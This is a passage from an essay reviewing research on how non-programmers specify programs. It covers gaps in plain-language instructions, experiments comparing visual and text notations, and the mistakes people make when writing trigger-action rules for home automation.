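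Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers (2001) studied the same question with people who couldn't program, including children who explained how the characters in the video game Pac-Man should behave. The children tended to write rules about what should happen when something else happened. Like Miller's students, they preferred to deal with a whole group at once instead of going through it one member at a time. Gil quotes a similar instruction from the same line of research, "Move everyone below the 5th place down by one". To do this with a list in a computer's memory, a program usually has to start at the bottom. If it starts at the top, the sixth entry overwrites the seventh before the seventh has moved. The instruction leaves out this detail, which a human scorekeeper would never need.

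### Courtesy or confusion

Miller saw two possible explanations for the gaps. The students might have had a complete solution in mind and expressed it badly, or they might not have had a complete solution. A system that interprets plain-language instructions could recover steps the speaker had in mind but left out, but it would have to supply any decisions the speaker never made.

An experiment by Galotti and Ganong, which Gil describes, supports the first explanation. People who wrote instructions for a Martian with no common sense included more detail, and more steps controlling the order of work, than people who wrote for another human. This suggests that people could supply at least some of the missing material, but left it out on purpose when writing for humans because, as Galotti and Ganong put it, "it is bad form to belabor the obvious".

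I would not expect courtesy alone to produce 54 gaps in one task and 16 in another of similar length, though.

Miller leaned towards the second explanation for complex problems, based on anecdotes from earlier work with novice programmers. His third task also has a gap that was not the students' fault. The list was meant to include people with 20 or more years of experience, but the files show only the year the company hired them. A 64-year-old photographer who joined last spring after four decades elsewhere is experienced by any ordinary standard, but would be left off a list based on hiring year.

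The study was small, and all six tasks concerned one set of files. The students also wrote for an imaginary clerk who could not reply, which Miller considered closer to programming than a real conversation would be. Still, Gil's survey suggests that the pattern is general. In one study it covers, half of the instructions did not say where to carry out the procedure, and only 30% included an overview. Yet Gil also found that learners generally learn from instruction this poor.

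### How listeners fill the gaps

Miller tried part of a student's instructions on about two dozen people with no training in programming. The student had written that the clerk should see if a person's age was greater than 50, then write the name on a list. Miller asked what to do if the person was younger, and they said that of course you just go on to the next one. When he asked whether the instructions implied that, they typically answered that it was what one would always do in such a situation.

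The philosopher Paul Grice described the understanding behind such answers as a set of maxims. Speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and should give as much information as the purpose requires but no more. The last maxim lets listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The instruction "rinse, and repeat" on a shampoo bottle describes an endless loop, but readers assume that the manufacturer would have said so if it meant something that odd. Galotti and Ganong guessed that people would find a label telling them to repeat the steps "one time only" laughable, or even insulting. Programmers constantly have to break this maxim. Someone who switches from code to English will probably start following it again, and so leave out more.

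The sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students an exercise that showed how much people leave out when they talk. In *Some essential features of common understandings* (Garfinkel, 1967), they wrote what was said in an ordinary conversation on the left of a sheet, and what the speakers understood they were talking about on the right. One student reported telling his wife that their son Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She asked, "Did you take him to the record store?" Her question makes sense only with the notes on the right. A penny in a meter meant that her husband had parked with Dana in the car, and she knew he had stopped at the record store either on the way to the nursery school or on the way back. When he said that they had been to the shoe repair shop, she asked, "What for?", which took the student 20 words to explain.

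The right-hand side is also incomplete, since it doesn't explain what a parking meter is or why it is news that a four-year-old reached one. Each explanation is in English, so it would need another column to explain it. Garfinkel concluded that a common understanding can't be a measured amount of prior agreement. Speakers often leave a remark vague and wait for the next one to make it clear, which he contrasted with picking a meaning from a list drawn up in advance. The probability formula for a good listener uses such a list, so it describes a single moment in a conversation better than the whole conversation.

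Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term *grounding* for the process by which two people get from a vague remark to a shared understanding. One person says something, and the other accepts it by giving some evidence that they understood. In one of their recordings, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. In their view, Alan did not succeed in asking his question just by uttering it, because Barbara still had to check what he had said.

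People look for positive signs that they have been understood, such as a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention, rather than relying on the absence of complaints. How much evidence they want depends on the purpose, because they need to understand each other only well enough for what they are doing. People don't usually repeat gossip back, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. An expert telling a novice how to assemble a pump mentioned "the spout", described it as looking like the end of an oil can, and waited for an "okay" before saying where to put it.

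### The reply to Dijkstra

Dijkstra compared two ways of writing instructions, and his argument is strong there but much weaker against a conversation. Clark and Brennan observe that speakers often don't bother to prepare a flawless sentence, even when they could. They say something rough and let the listener help, because this takes less work in total than getting the sentence right alone. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort. Dijkstra's premise that communicating is itself work can therefore count against him, since conversation can reduce the total work as well as increase it.

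The trade can be written out. Let *F* be the effort of writing a full formal specification and *s* the effort of a short request. If the listener then asks *n* questions at a cost of *q* each, and checking the result takes *v*, plain language is less work for the user when

*s* + *nq* + *v* < *F* + *w*

where *w* is the effort of checking the result of the formal version. Dijkstra's machine was an obedient one that asked nothing, so every gap in the request ended up in *v*. A good listener keeps *n* small by knowing the conventions, and keeps *v* small by raising the doubtful points before acting.

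Researchers were already planning such a machine when Dijkstra wrote. Heidorn's *Automatic Programming Through Natural Language Dialogue* surveyed four projects that aimed to discuss a user's requirements in ordinary language and then produce a program. Much later, in *TellMe*, Gil, Ratnakar and Fritz (2011) built a system that took instructions phrased as people would give them to one another, filled gaps by reasoning from its existing knowledge, and asked follow-up questions about some of the rest. In preliminary studies, non-programmers could easily specify complex procedures of several steps. This is direct evidence against the claim that such machines must be hard to use, but it is weak because it comes from early studies of a research prototype.

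In the blog post *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, Vivek Haldar defends building programs by describing them to a language model. He points out that companies already specify most of their software in ordinary language. Product managers write down roughly what they want, engineers build something, and the two groups go back and forth until they agree it is good enough. If a business application had a clear definition of correctness from the start, the managers could hand over a document and would not need to speak to the engineers again. Haldar accepts Dijkstra's argument for compilers and operating systems, where correctness does have a clear meaning, but thinks it doesn't apply to most of what people build today.

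He is right about how companies work, but the engineers in his example do more than translate. They notice that the document doesn't cover what happens when a customer has two accounts, and they ask. Plain language worked for the managers because their readers could think in code. A language model can do the engineers' job only if it notices the same gaps, and how often it raises them is separate from how well it writes code.

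The medium also matters. Two people in a room can point at things and see each other frown. People typing to each other on screens can't, though they can scroll back to what was said. Clark and Brennan add that when changing speakers takes more effort, people try to do more within each turn. Someone typing to a machine may therefore write a long request, with no chance for the listener to ask "which spout?" halfway through. If the machine replies only with a finished program, that program may be poor evidence of understanding, as with the two programs for removing duplicates.

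The machine also can't ask about everything. Garfinkel had 23 students insist, in ordinary conversation, that friends explain commonplace remarks. A woman who mentioned a flat tyre, and was asked what she meant, replied with hostility that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. A husband who mentioned the bedsteads in old films was asked which films he meant, and eventually told his wife to drop dead. The students reported 25 such encounters, and Garfinkel printed typical excerpts without counting how many ended badly. Users might forgive a machine more than they would a spouse. But the friends could have answered the questions, and were annoyed because anyone who knew them should not have needed to ask.

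## Does drawing a program make it easier?

Visual programming languages are meant to keep the exactness of code without its spelling and punctuation. In a boxes-and-wires language, each box does one job, such as comparing two numbers, and each wire carries a result from one box to the next. Scientists and engineers use a well-known example, LabVIEW, to control laboratory equipment, and its programs look like circuit diagrams. In a block language, such as the teaching language Scratch, the user snaps together blocks shaped like jigsaw pieces.

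Suppose a household wants a machine to follow this rule: "If it's dark or foggy and someone arrives, turn on the porch light." In a text language the rule might look like this:

`if (dark or foggy) and someone_arrives: turn_on(porch_light)`

Someone drawing the porch light rule with boxes and wires would put three boxes on the left, one each for darkness, fog and arrivals. Wires from the darkness and fog boxes would lead to a box marked OR. Wires from OR and the arrivals box would lead to a box marked AND, and a wire would run from AND to the porch light. In a block language, the user would drag out an "if" block, put an "and" block in its condition slot, and put an "or" block in one of the two slots in "and".

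All three versions turn the light on only when someone arrives. The English sentence could also mean that the light should be on whenever it is dark, even if nobody arrives, as well as when someone arrives in fog. A user who wanted that would have to move the brackets, the wires or the blocks. In every version, somebody still has to decide how low the sun must be before it counts as dark.

Ritschel, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Block-based or graph-based?*, discuss a similar condition in Scratch, where a character moves if it is touching black or touching grey and touching an edge. The blocks read like an English sentence, which is ambiguous unless the reader looks closely at the blocks' outlines.

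### Pictures need grammar too

Many supporters of visual programming hoped that pictures would do away with grammar. In *Metacognitive Theories of Visual Programming*, Blackwell (1996) reviewed about 140 papers on the subject and found 41 that made substantial claims about how visual programming helps people think. The most common theme, raised by 19 authors, was that pictures are natural or intuitive. Some promised that people could program without training, or even if they were "computer illiterates". Sixteen authors discussed gains in productivity, but Blackwell found no experiments behind these claims. He also objected that every notation has a syntax. A wire can join only some boxes, and the machine can't interpret a drawing that breaks those rules.

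If the earlier porch-light request fits 256 programs, a graphical tool that can produce all of them needs 256 different diagrams, and the user has to click and drag enough to specify the one they want. Good defaults reduce this work for people who want something typical, but they do the same in a text language.

A tool can be much simpler if it does less. A menu with four kinds of arrival requires only one choice. But users soon want something that isn't on the menu, and designers respond by adding ways to combine conditions, repeat steps, store values and reuse a group of steps under one name. These additions turn the tool into a programming language, even if nobody types anything. With enough memory, people can use it to build any program that a text language can express, but they also have to learn what each element does, which elements fit together and how to find the mistake when the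 result is wrong.

A diagram could still be a better language than text for people to read and write, and researchers have tested this directly.

### Reading a decision forwards and backwards

The first tests used text alone. In *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers* (1977), Green asked programmers what a program with conditionals would do in a given situation, and what would have to be true for it to reach a given point.

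How hard each question is depends on how the program sets out its conditions. Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997), in *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*, print a sample set of cooking rules in two textual notations. Slightly simplified, the nested version is:

```
if leafy:
    if green: grill
    else:
        if hairy: roast
        else: boil
else:
    if cold: boil
    else: fry
```

A *forward* question gives the facts and asks for the action. If the food is leafy and hairy but not green, the reader works down the page and arrives at "roast". A *backward* question gives the action and asks for the facts. To find out when to boil something, the reader has to spot both places where "boil" appears and work outwards from each. That is easier if every line starts with the action:

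```
grill:  leafy and green
roast:  leafy and hairy, but not green
boil:   leafy, but neither green nor hairy; or cold and not leafy
fry:    neither leafy nor cold
```

This version makes forward questions harder, because the reader may have to check several lines before finding the one that applies. Gilmore and Green's more general *match-mismatch hypothesis* is that people solve a problem more easily when the notation's structure matches the problem's. If it is right, no notation can be best for every problem.

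LabVIEW has a conditional of each kind. Its "boxes" are nested frames with true/false switches, and the reader flips a switch to see what happens in the other case. Its "gates" are a wiring diagram, with conditions on the left, actions on the right and symbols for AND, OR and NOT in between. Green, Petre and Bellamy (1991) compared boxes and gates with the two textual notations. Their five participants had used LabVIEW for at least six months and had five to fifteen years of programming experience. Each answered 16 questions on a screen, two for each combination of format (text or diagram), structure (nested or action-based) and question type (forward or backward). The researchers had not predicted whether text or diagrams would do better.

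*Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, reports that answers took about twice as long with visual notations as with text (F(1,4) = 52.13, p = 0.002). The F value means that the average gap was about seven times its standard error. With only five people, a ratio that large is possible only if all of them were slower with the diagrams. Matching the notation to the question helped, as the hypothesis predicted, but by less than the researchers had expected.

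Green and Petre published the results again in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (1992). In it, they complained that earlier claims for visual languages had been "strong, simple-minded statements" made with little regard for experiments.

Five people is a very small group, and all of them may have had far more practice with text than with LabVIEW. Kiper and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 16 screens and ten experienced programmers, none of whom knew LabVIEW well. They excluded one man from the analysis because he had extraordinary trouble, particularly with the diagrams, so the results for the remaining nine probably make the diagrams look slightly better than they should.

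| Notation | Mean response time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gates (wiring diagram) | 193 | 82 |
| Boxes (frames with switches) | 107 | 51 |
| Text, nested conditions | 67 | 37 |
| Text, action first | 57 | 19 |

The gap between the two diagrams is larger than the gap between the boxes and either kind of text. People had complained that the wires in the gates diagram were hard to follow, especially where they crossed. So Kiper and colleagues changed the software to highlight the wires leading to an action when someone clicked on it, and added a similar feature for conditions. A second group of nine programmers averaged 92 seconds with the new version. But this group was also about 13% faster on the unchanged notations, so a fairer figure is 104 seconds. Tracing wires had apparently taken nearly half of the original time, but the improved diagram was still slower than text.

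The second experiment also included engineers, support staff and technical managers who worked with technology but didn't regularly write programs. They too were faster with text, but diagrams slowed them down by a smaller percentage than they slowed the programmers (p = 0.042). Kiper and colleagues took this as a sign that diagrams may suit such people better. This is weak evidence, because the measure was the extra time for diagrams divided by the time for text. Someone who reads text slowly will have a smaller percentage slowdown even if they read diagrams no faster than a programmer does.

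Moher and colleagues (1993) used the same questions to test *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens move between circles to show what a system is doing. Readers did worse with two of the three designs than with the corresponding text, and there was no significant difference for the third. Trained readers might have done better with all three, but the claims in Blackwell's survey imply that no training should be needed.

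### Where diagrams did better

Conditionals are sometimes easier to understand as a diagram than as text. Blackwell and colleagues report an experiment in which Scanlan (1989) showed programming students conditional logic as either a flowchart or pseudocode, an informal text version of a program. He then asked which conditions would trigger a given action. The students understood the flowcharts faster and answered questions about them more accurately, whether the logic was simple or complex.

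These were backward questions, like half of those in the LabVIEW experiments, but the result was the opposite. One possible reason is that a flowchart gives each sequence of decisions its own path, whereas wires in a gates diagram merge and cross. Scanlan's students also had less experience reading code than Green's professionals. The experiments don't show which difference mattered more.

The advantage Scanlan found for flowcharts does not extend to programming as a whole. In five earlier experiments, Shneiderman and colleagues (1977) gave some people detailed flowcharts while they wrote, read, debugged or changed programs, and found no significant difference between them and people without flowcharts.

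When Curtis and colleagues (1989) found prose the weakest format, they were trying to separate the features of a flowchart. They expressed a program's documentation in ordinary prose, a restricted set of phrases or graphical symbols, and laid it out as a plain sequence, a branching diagram or a hierarchy. Professional Fortran programmers used all nine combinations to understand, write, debug and modify programs.

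Wording mattered more than layout, although restricted phrases and symbols worked almost equally well. Branching layouts helped with some tasks that depended on the order in which a program runs its steps, but for most tasks no format worked better than restricted phrases in a plain sequence, which is close to ordinary code. Much of the benefit that people attribute to pictures may therefore come from replacing loose prose with a small fixed vocabulary, which a text language also does.

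The information in a document can matter more than whether it is presented in words or a diagram. In *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation*, Shneiderman gave people a 223-line program with different kinds of documentation. A description of how the program organised its data helped more than a description of the order of its steps, in both words and diagrams.

The best evidence for wires comes from a fairer comparison than the first LabVIEW experiment. Whitley, Novick and Fisher (2001), in *Advantages of a Visual Representation for Computer Programming*, taught part of LabVIEW to 31 advanced computer science students in a 90-minute lecture. Fifteen of them learned the diagrams, and the other 16 learned a textual notation that expressed the same flow of data. Both groups then spent up to 90 minutes on three kinds of problem:

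- In the debugging problems, students compared a program with a written specification and looked for its one error.
- In the parallelism problems, they had to say in which order pairs of operations could run.
- In the tracing problems, they worked out a program's output from its input.

The students with diagrams were faster and more accurate at debugging and parallelism. In tracing, the groups were about equally accurate, but the students with diagrams took longer. The paper doesn't report the size of these differences.

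The parallelism result makes sense because a diagram shows directly which steps depend on each other. In the three lines `a = x + 1`, `b = y * 2` and `c = a + b`, the first two can run in either order, because neither uses the other's result, but the third has to wait for both. A reader of the text finds this out by comparing the names on each line. In the diagram, no path of wires connects the first two boxes, and both have wires leading to the third. To trace a program, though, the reader has to go through every step, and text already puts the steps in a convenient order.

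Pandey and Burnett (1993) found an advantage for a visual language when people wrote programs rather than read them. They asked people to solve problems about matrices, which are grids of numbers, in one of three languages. With Forms/3, a visual research language, 73% of the solutions were completely correct, compared with 53% for a modified version of the text language APL and 40% for Pascal. Blackwell and colleagues call this the strongest controlled study in favour of visual languages. They add that it compared whole languages and their editing software, so something other than the pictures may have made the difference. The 13-point gap between APL and Pascal supports their caution, because both are text languages and pictures cannot explain it.

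Reports from industry are more enthusiastic. Baroth and Hartsough (1995) describe two teams that built the same system in parallel for three months, one in LabVIEW and the other in the text language C. The LabVIEW team got much further. Baroth and Hartsough also report benefits from more than 40 other projects and attribute them to better communication. Their customers were scientists and engineers who were used to circuit diagrams, so they could follow the program and discuss it with the developers.

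A customer who can read the program may notice that it does the wrong thing before it is finished. The laboratory experiments could not have detected this benefit because people read the programs alone. But the LabVIEW comparison involved only one pair of teams, which may have differed in skill. LabVIEW also comes with a large library of ready-made components, and a C team with an equivalent library might have caught up.

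### What each notation makes easy or hard

Because the results varied so much, many researchers stopped asking whether pictures are better than text. Green had already begun to describe notations by a set of properties called the *cognitive dimensions*, any of which can help with one task and hinder another. The porch light rule illustrates five of them.

*Closeness of mapping* is how closely the notation resembles the problem. An electrical engineer may recognise the gates diagram at once, because engineers use the same symbols for circuits. The rest of the household has to learn the symbol for AND, and may find the word "and" easier.

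A *hidden dependency* is a connection between two parts of a program that the reader can't fully see. If the text version defines "foggy" 300 lines above the rule, someone who changes the definition may not realise that it affects the porch light. A wire from the fog sensor to the light makes the connection visible. Showing connections is probably the biggest advantage of boxes and wires, and it fits the results of Whitley and colleagues.

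*Viscosity* is the effort it takes to make a change. Suppose the household decides that darkness alone should turn on the light, and that arrivals should matter only in fog. In the text, the user moves a pair of brackets. In the wiring diagram, the user has to replace three of the five wires and probably rearrange the boxes so that the new wires don't cross. Blocks make it easy to move a whole command, but Ritschel and colleagues point out that regrouping a condition can mean taking most of it apart and rebuilding it.

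*Diffuseness* is the number of symbols or the amount of space a notation needs to express something. The porch-light rule is one short line of text, but as a wiring diagram it takes six boxes and five wires.

*Secondary notation* is everything that helps a reader but makes no difference to the machine, such as spacing, colour and the grouping of related parts. In a diagram, the position of each box can show the reader what belongs together. Petre and Green watched expert electronics designers use such groupings. Inexperienced LabVIEW programmers didn't seem to notice them, and they also changed strategy in the middle of a task. Petre and Green concluded that people have to learn to read diagrams, and that a good layout is of little use to someone who hasn't.

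These properties affect one another. For example, a designer can reduce viscosity by letting the user define "foggy" once and refer to it everywhere, but each reference may be a hidden dependency.

The programmer L. Peter Deutsch made a blunter objection, now called the *Deutsch limit*. He said that a screen has room for no more than about 50 visual elements, and asked how anyone was supposed to write an operating system that way. The exact number depends on the screen, but running out of room is a real problem. At 50 elements per screen, a diagram of a program with 5,000 elements would fill 100 screens. The same program written as text would fill 17, if each screen held 50 lines with six elements per line.

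Visual languages usually deal with the Deutsch limit by putting diagrams inside boxes. If each of 50 boxes contains a diagram of 50 more, two levels hold 2,500 elements and three levels hold 125,000. But someone looking at the outermost level can't see what connects to what inside the boxes, so hidden dependencies return. Blackwell observed that they are then just as troublesome in a visual language as in text. Large visual programs are therefore possible despite the Deutsch limit, but they lose much of the advantage that wires give small ones.

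Burnett and colleagues argued in 1995 that visual languages could handle large problems, but there was little experimental evidence either way. Whitley and Blackwell (1997) reported that professional LabVIEW users had more practical worries, such as how to print a program or show what had changed between two versions. Programmers have had simple ways to do both with text for decades. Someone who only wants to automate a porch light may never need to do either, and the anthropologist Bonnie Nardi predicted in 1993 that visual languages would succeed best with people who had small tasks of their own.

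### Blocks for beginners

Block languages lack most of the advantages of wires. Their programs read from top to bottom like text, and their shapes don't show where a value comes from. They do help with a beginner's first problems. In *Comparing Block-Based and Text-Based Programming in High School Computer Science Classrooms*, Weintrop and Wilensky (2017) explain that two blocks snap together only if the result is grammatical. A user can't forget a bracket or put a number where a command belongs. A menu also lists the commands, so the user doesn't have to remember their names or spelling.

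Weintrop and Wilensky compared two classes at the same school over the first five weeks of a programming course. Both followed the same curriculum in the same software, but one class built its programs from blocks and the other typed them. Both classes improved, but the block class improved more and became more interested in taking further courses. The text class was more likely to think that the lessons resembled professional programming and were improving their skills. The classes did not differ in confidence or enjoyment. Because there was only one class of each kind, a good week or a few keen students could explain some of the gap.

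A laboratory experiment with older beginners supports the same conclusion. Tsai, Chien and colleagues (2025), in *How block-based programming supports novice learners’ coding comprehension*, tracked the eye movements of 70 college students as they read programs in Scratch or Python. The Scratch group understood the programs better and responded faster, while the Python group spent more time looking at irrelevant parts of the code.

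*Meta-analyses* average the results of many such experiments. To make different tests comparable, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores within the groups. A result of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. Two of these analyses seem to disagree sharply.

*Block-based versus text-based programming environments on novice student learning outcomes* (Xu, Ritzhaupt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 publications that compared blocks with text. The average effect size for cognitive outcomes, meaning what students knew or could do, was 0.245 in favour of blocks. If that were exact, the average block student would score higher than about 60% of the text students. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.078 to 0.567, so the data were also compatible with no benefit (p = 0.137). The average effect size for attitudes was 0.195, which was not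 significant either.

*Effects of Block-Based Visual Programming on K-12 Students' Learning Outcomes* (Yu, Yu and Li, 2025) combined 29 studies of school pupils and found an overall average effect size of 0.769. For cognitive outcomes alone, which is the fairer comparison with Xu and colleagues, the average was 0.698. With an effect of that size, the average pupil using blocks would do better than about 76% of the comparison group.

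The most likely reason for the difference is that the comparison groups were doing different things. Xu and colleagues asked whether blocks teach programming better than text does. Yu and colleagues asked more broadly how block programming affects learning, and found larger effects in mathematics. When students learned maths with Scratch, the comparison group was probably taking ordinary maths lessons, not learning Python. A large advantage over ordinary lessons would show that programming projects are a good way to teach, but not that blocks are better than text.

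The studies also differ in quality and age. Yu and colleagues found larger effects in *quasi-experiments*, which compare existing classes instead of assigning pupils to groups at random, so differences between the classes can look like effects of the software. Effects were also larger in more recent studies, and Xu and colleagues included none after 2019. Xu and colleagues also found some signs of publication bias, which usually exaggerates an average because unsuccessful experiments are less likely to be published. A third analysis, which covers 29 studies up to the end of 2019, gives a figure in between, 0.47, in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Moderators of Block-Based Visual Programming on Student Learning*.

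The estimate by Xu and colleagues is more relevant to somebody choosing between blocks and text, and it suggests that blocks probably help beginners a little. Weintrop and Wilensky also cite a study by Price and Barnes in which students learned about as much either way but finished their activities faster with blocks. This would make sense if blocks mainly help people avoid typing mistakes and find the right command, which Brooks would have called accidental difficulties.

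### One robot, two jobs

Adults who want to automate something at work have less time to learn than schoolchildren, and their programs can be just as complicated. Ritschel and colleagues recruited 113 people online who had no programming experience to program a simulated factory robot that carried items between workstations. Everyone used blocks to tell the robot what to do. One group also used blocks to specify when it should act, while the other drew a graph of boxes and arrows. These specifications could involve several conditions joined by "and" and "or". There was no text group, so the experiment compares only two graphical notations.

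The block group did better than the graph group. The researchers had good reasons to expect graphs to help, since arrows show how the parts of a complicated condition fit together. In the first task, however, 71% of the block group succeeded within the half-hour limit, compared with 54% of the graph group. In the second, the figures were 51% and 37%, though the difference in completion over time was significant only for the first task. The block group was also better at choosing the correct description of a finished condition. For one example, 50 of 58 people chose correctly, compared with 34 of 52 in the graph group.

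People who had used the graphs rated them lower than block users rated blocks. Yet the block users tended to prefer a graph when Ritschel and colleagues showed them one for a condition they had just read. One called it "much better and more intuitive". But the researchers had arranged the graph neatly, and this participant had never had to untangle one. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which people say they find pictures easier.

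In the second task, the robot had to run two production lines at once, and participants received a working program for one of them. The obvious solution was to copy that program and change the names of the workstations. The copy ran, but the robot sometimes picked up an item from one line and put it down on the other. To prevent this, participants had to add a condition that the instructions didn't mention. Neither the shape of a block nor an arrow on a graph could show them that it was missing. Blocks ruled out every grammatical mistake, but about half of the participants who used them still failed to produce a working program in time.

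## What goes wrong when people automate homes and offices without code?

A *trigger-action rule* has even less grammar than a program made of blocks. The user picks a trigger from one menu, such as "it begins to rain", and an action from another, such as "close the window". The software joins them into "if it begins to rain, then close the window". The user has no brackets to forget and can hardly put the pieces together wrongly, so any remaining problems must come from something other than grammar.

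The best-known service of this kind is IFTTT, short for "if this, then that". It already had millions of users when Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, studied how people understand such rules. IFTTT allowed only one trigger per rule at the time, but other systems let users add conditions. *TAPFixer* (2024), a paper on repairing home automations, writes the fuller form as

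*r* := ⟨*t*, *c*⟩ ↦ *a*

When the trigger *t* occurs, the system checks the condition *c*, and carries out the action *a* only if *c* is true.

Early results for trigger-action programming, in which people write if-then rules for their devices, were encouraging. Brown University (2014) announced research by Blase Ur, Michael Littman and colleagues and called the approach "a powerful and intuitive means of talking to smart home gadgets". The team had asked people what they wanted a smart home to do, and every wish that needed programming fitted the if-then form. People who used the team's interface, which allowed several triggers, correctly built the rules they were assigned about 80% of the time.

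That is a good score for a single rule, but a household with ten rules, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, would have about an 11% chance of getting them all right on the first attempt.

### If it is snowing, set the heating to 75

Huang and Cakmak thought that menus like IFTTT's hid two distinctions. One is between triggers that are events and triggers that are states. An *event* happens at a moment, as when the doorbell rings or the temperature drops below freezing. A *state* is true or false over a period, as in "it is raining" or "nobody is home".

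Actions also differ in how they end. An *instantaneous* action, such as sending an email, is over at once. An *extended* action, such as brewing a pot of coffee, takes a few minutes and then finishes by itself. A *sustained* action, such as turning on a light, leaves a device in a new condition until something changes it back.

The rule "If it is snowing, then turn the thermostat to 75 degrees" (24 °C) combines a state with a sustained action, and its wording leaves unclear when the heating should start and stop. The software could act once, when the snow begins, or at any time while snow is falling. If someone turns the thermostat down by hand during a snowstorm, software that keeps checking the weather will turn it up again. When the snow stops, the thermostat could turn off or stay at 75 until someone changes it.

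In their second study, Huang and Cakmak asked 42 people, recruited online, what this rule would do:

| When the heating starts | Stays on after the snow stops | Turns off when the snow stops |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as it starts snowing | 20 people | 13 people |
| At any time while it is snowing | 7 people | 2 people |

Fewer than half of these people supported the most popular interpretation, so whichever one a manufacturer builds, most of them would have expected something else.

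People also interpret rules with the same grammar differently depending on the subject. In the first study, which had 60 participants, 46 thought that a rule beginning "If it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm" could act at any time during that hour. Only six thought the same of "If it is raining". The other 54 expected the action within ten minutes of the first rain, most of them within one minute. The trigger also affected how long people expected the action to last. 36 people thought that lights turned on because "it turns 10:00 am" would stay on, but only 18 thought so when the trigger was "it is raining". These are reasonable guesses about clocks and weather, but the software has no rule for distinguishing the two.

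### Rules that never start and rules that never stop

The distinction between events and states matters more once a rule can have several triggers. Two states combine into another state, as in "it is snowing and I am at home". An event and a state combine into an event, so "the doorbell rings and it is between three and five" happens when the bell rings during those two hours. A combination of two events almost never occurs, because both have to happen at exactly the same moment.

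Huang and Cakmak gave 42 participants a menu interface modelled on IFTTT and asked them to automate a small reward, an email telling them they had arrived on time whenever they got to work by nine. Half of them wrote a rule that sends the email "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". If the software treats events within the same minute as simultaneous, this rule works only when someone arrives at 9:00, and never when they arrive early. Someone equally likely to arrive at any minute between 8:45 and 9:15 would get the email about once every 30 working days.

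Nine people wrote a rule that works, "If it turns 9:00 am and I am currently at work", and three found another correct solution. The options "arrive at" and "am currently at" were next to each other in the menu, so the others had probably seen both. Huang and Cakmak suggest that people think of having arrived as something that stays true all day. In conversation they'd be right, since a colleague who asks at noon "Has she arrived?" wants to know whether she is there.

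In another task, people had to write rules that kept the thermostat off as much as possible but set it to 72 °F (22 °C) if the temperature outside was below 40 °F (4 °C). Thirty-three people wrote only the rule that turns the heating on, so it would start the first time it got cold enough and never turn off. Six also wrote the rule that turns it off, and the remaining three made other mistakes.

Huang and Cakmak think people probably left out the second rule because they believed the heating would turn itself off, but that can explain only some of the omissions. When the same 42 people later answered the question about snow, 27 said the thermostat would not turn off by itself. At most nine of those 27 had written both heating rules or made a different mistake, so at least 18 had written only the "on" rule but answered correctly about a very similar one. These people seem to have left out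 the "off" rule less because they misunderstood the software than because they had not considered whether they needed it. The question about snow may have drawn their attention to the issue.

These results don't contradict the 80% that Ur's team found. Of the 42 people, 30 (71%) succeeded at a more ordinary task, setting up an email alert for when someone is in the house while everyone is at work. Most of the rest left out the working hours, so they would have received an email whenever they moved around at home. Earlier studies also didn't separate events from states, so a participant could build the requested rule and still be wrong about when it would run.

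The participants were automating an imaginary house to suit someone else's wishes, and people might think harder when automating their own homes. Huang and Cakmak also acknowledge that the exact wording of the tasks mattered. But the wording of real menus matters just as much, and they suggest changing it. A menu could offer "when" for events and "as long as" for states. The rule "as long as it is snowing, set the thermostat to 75, otherwise turn it off" includes a place for the missing decision about what to do when it isn't snowing, and a user would be unlikely to leave it blank without noticing.

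### Finding the faulty rule

Mistakes like these are more than a minor nuisance because they are hard to find by reading through the rules. People tend to misread the rules that don't work. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury and colleagues identified ten classes of bug, which involve the order of events, timing or mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people a set of rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked what each rule would do. For most of the ten classes, people were worse at predicting what the rules with bugs would do.

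*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough study of how people repair faulty rules. The researchers watched 30 people for a total of 84 hours in a simulated three-dimensional house with 162 devices. Each person received five sets of rules that almost worked, experienced each fault in the simulator and then tried to fix it. Ten people had only the ordinary menus. No more than two of those ten produced a completely correct repair on any of the four harder tasks, and five did on the easiest, which only required changing the time in one rule.

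The rules in this study had the form "IF event WHILE state THEN action", which separates events from states, a distinction that IFTTT's wording leaves out. A tutorial explained the distinction beforehand. (The published description of the tutorial mistakenly puts states under IF and events under WHILE, so even people who study the distinction can evidently confuse the two.) Participants with the ordinary menus still confused the parts of a rule in 21 of their 50 sessions, and all 21 ended in failure. Some added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule because they believed it would then also run at ten, but the addition stopped it from running at any other time. Another participant wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11 pm "WHILE the gate is closed", and expected the system to close the gate.

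Participants also went wrong by treating separate rules as if they could overrule each other. In one task, a rule opened the blind whenever the light indoors fell below a certain level, to keep the room bright, so the blind sometimes opened while people were asleep. Several participants added a rule to close the blind at 10 pm, but that rule runs only once a night. If the sleeper switches off the lamp at eleven, the room goes dark and the old rule opens the blind again. The fix was to stop the old rule from running when it is dark outside, but four of the ten people using ordinary menus didn't know that the house had an outdoor light sensor.

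Programming experience helped a little overall but hindered people on one task, which was to make a garage door close once nothing was in its path. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up because they wanted a loop (code that would keep checking the sensor) and the system had none. The solution was a single rule, "IF the infrared sensor stops detecting something, THEN close the garage door".

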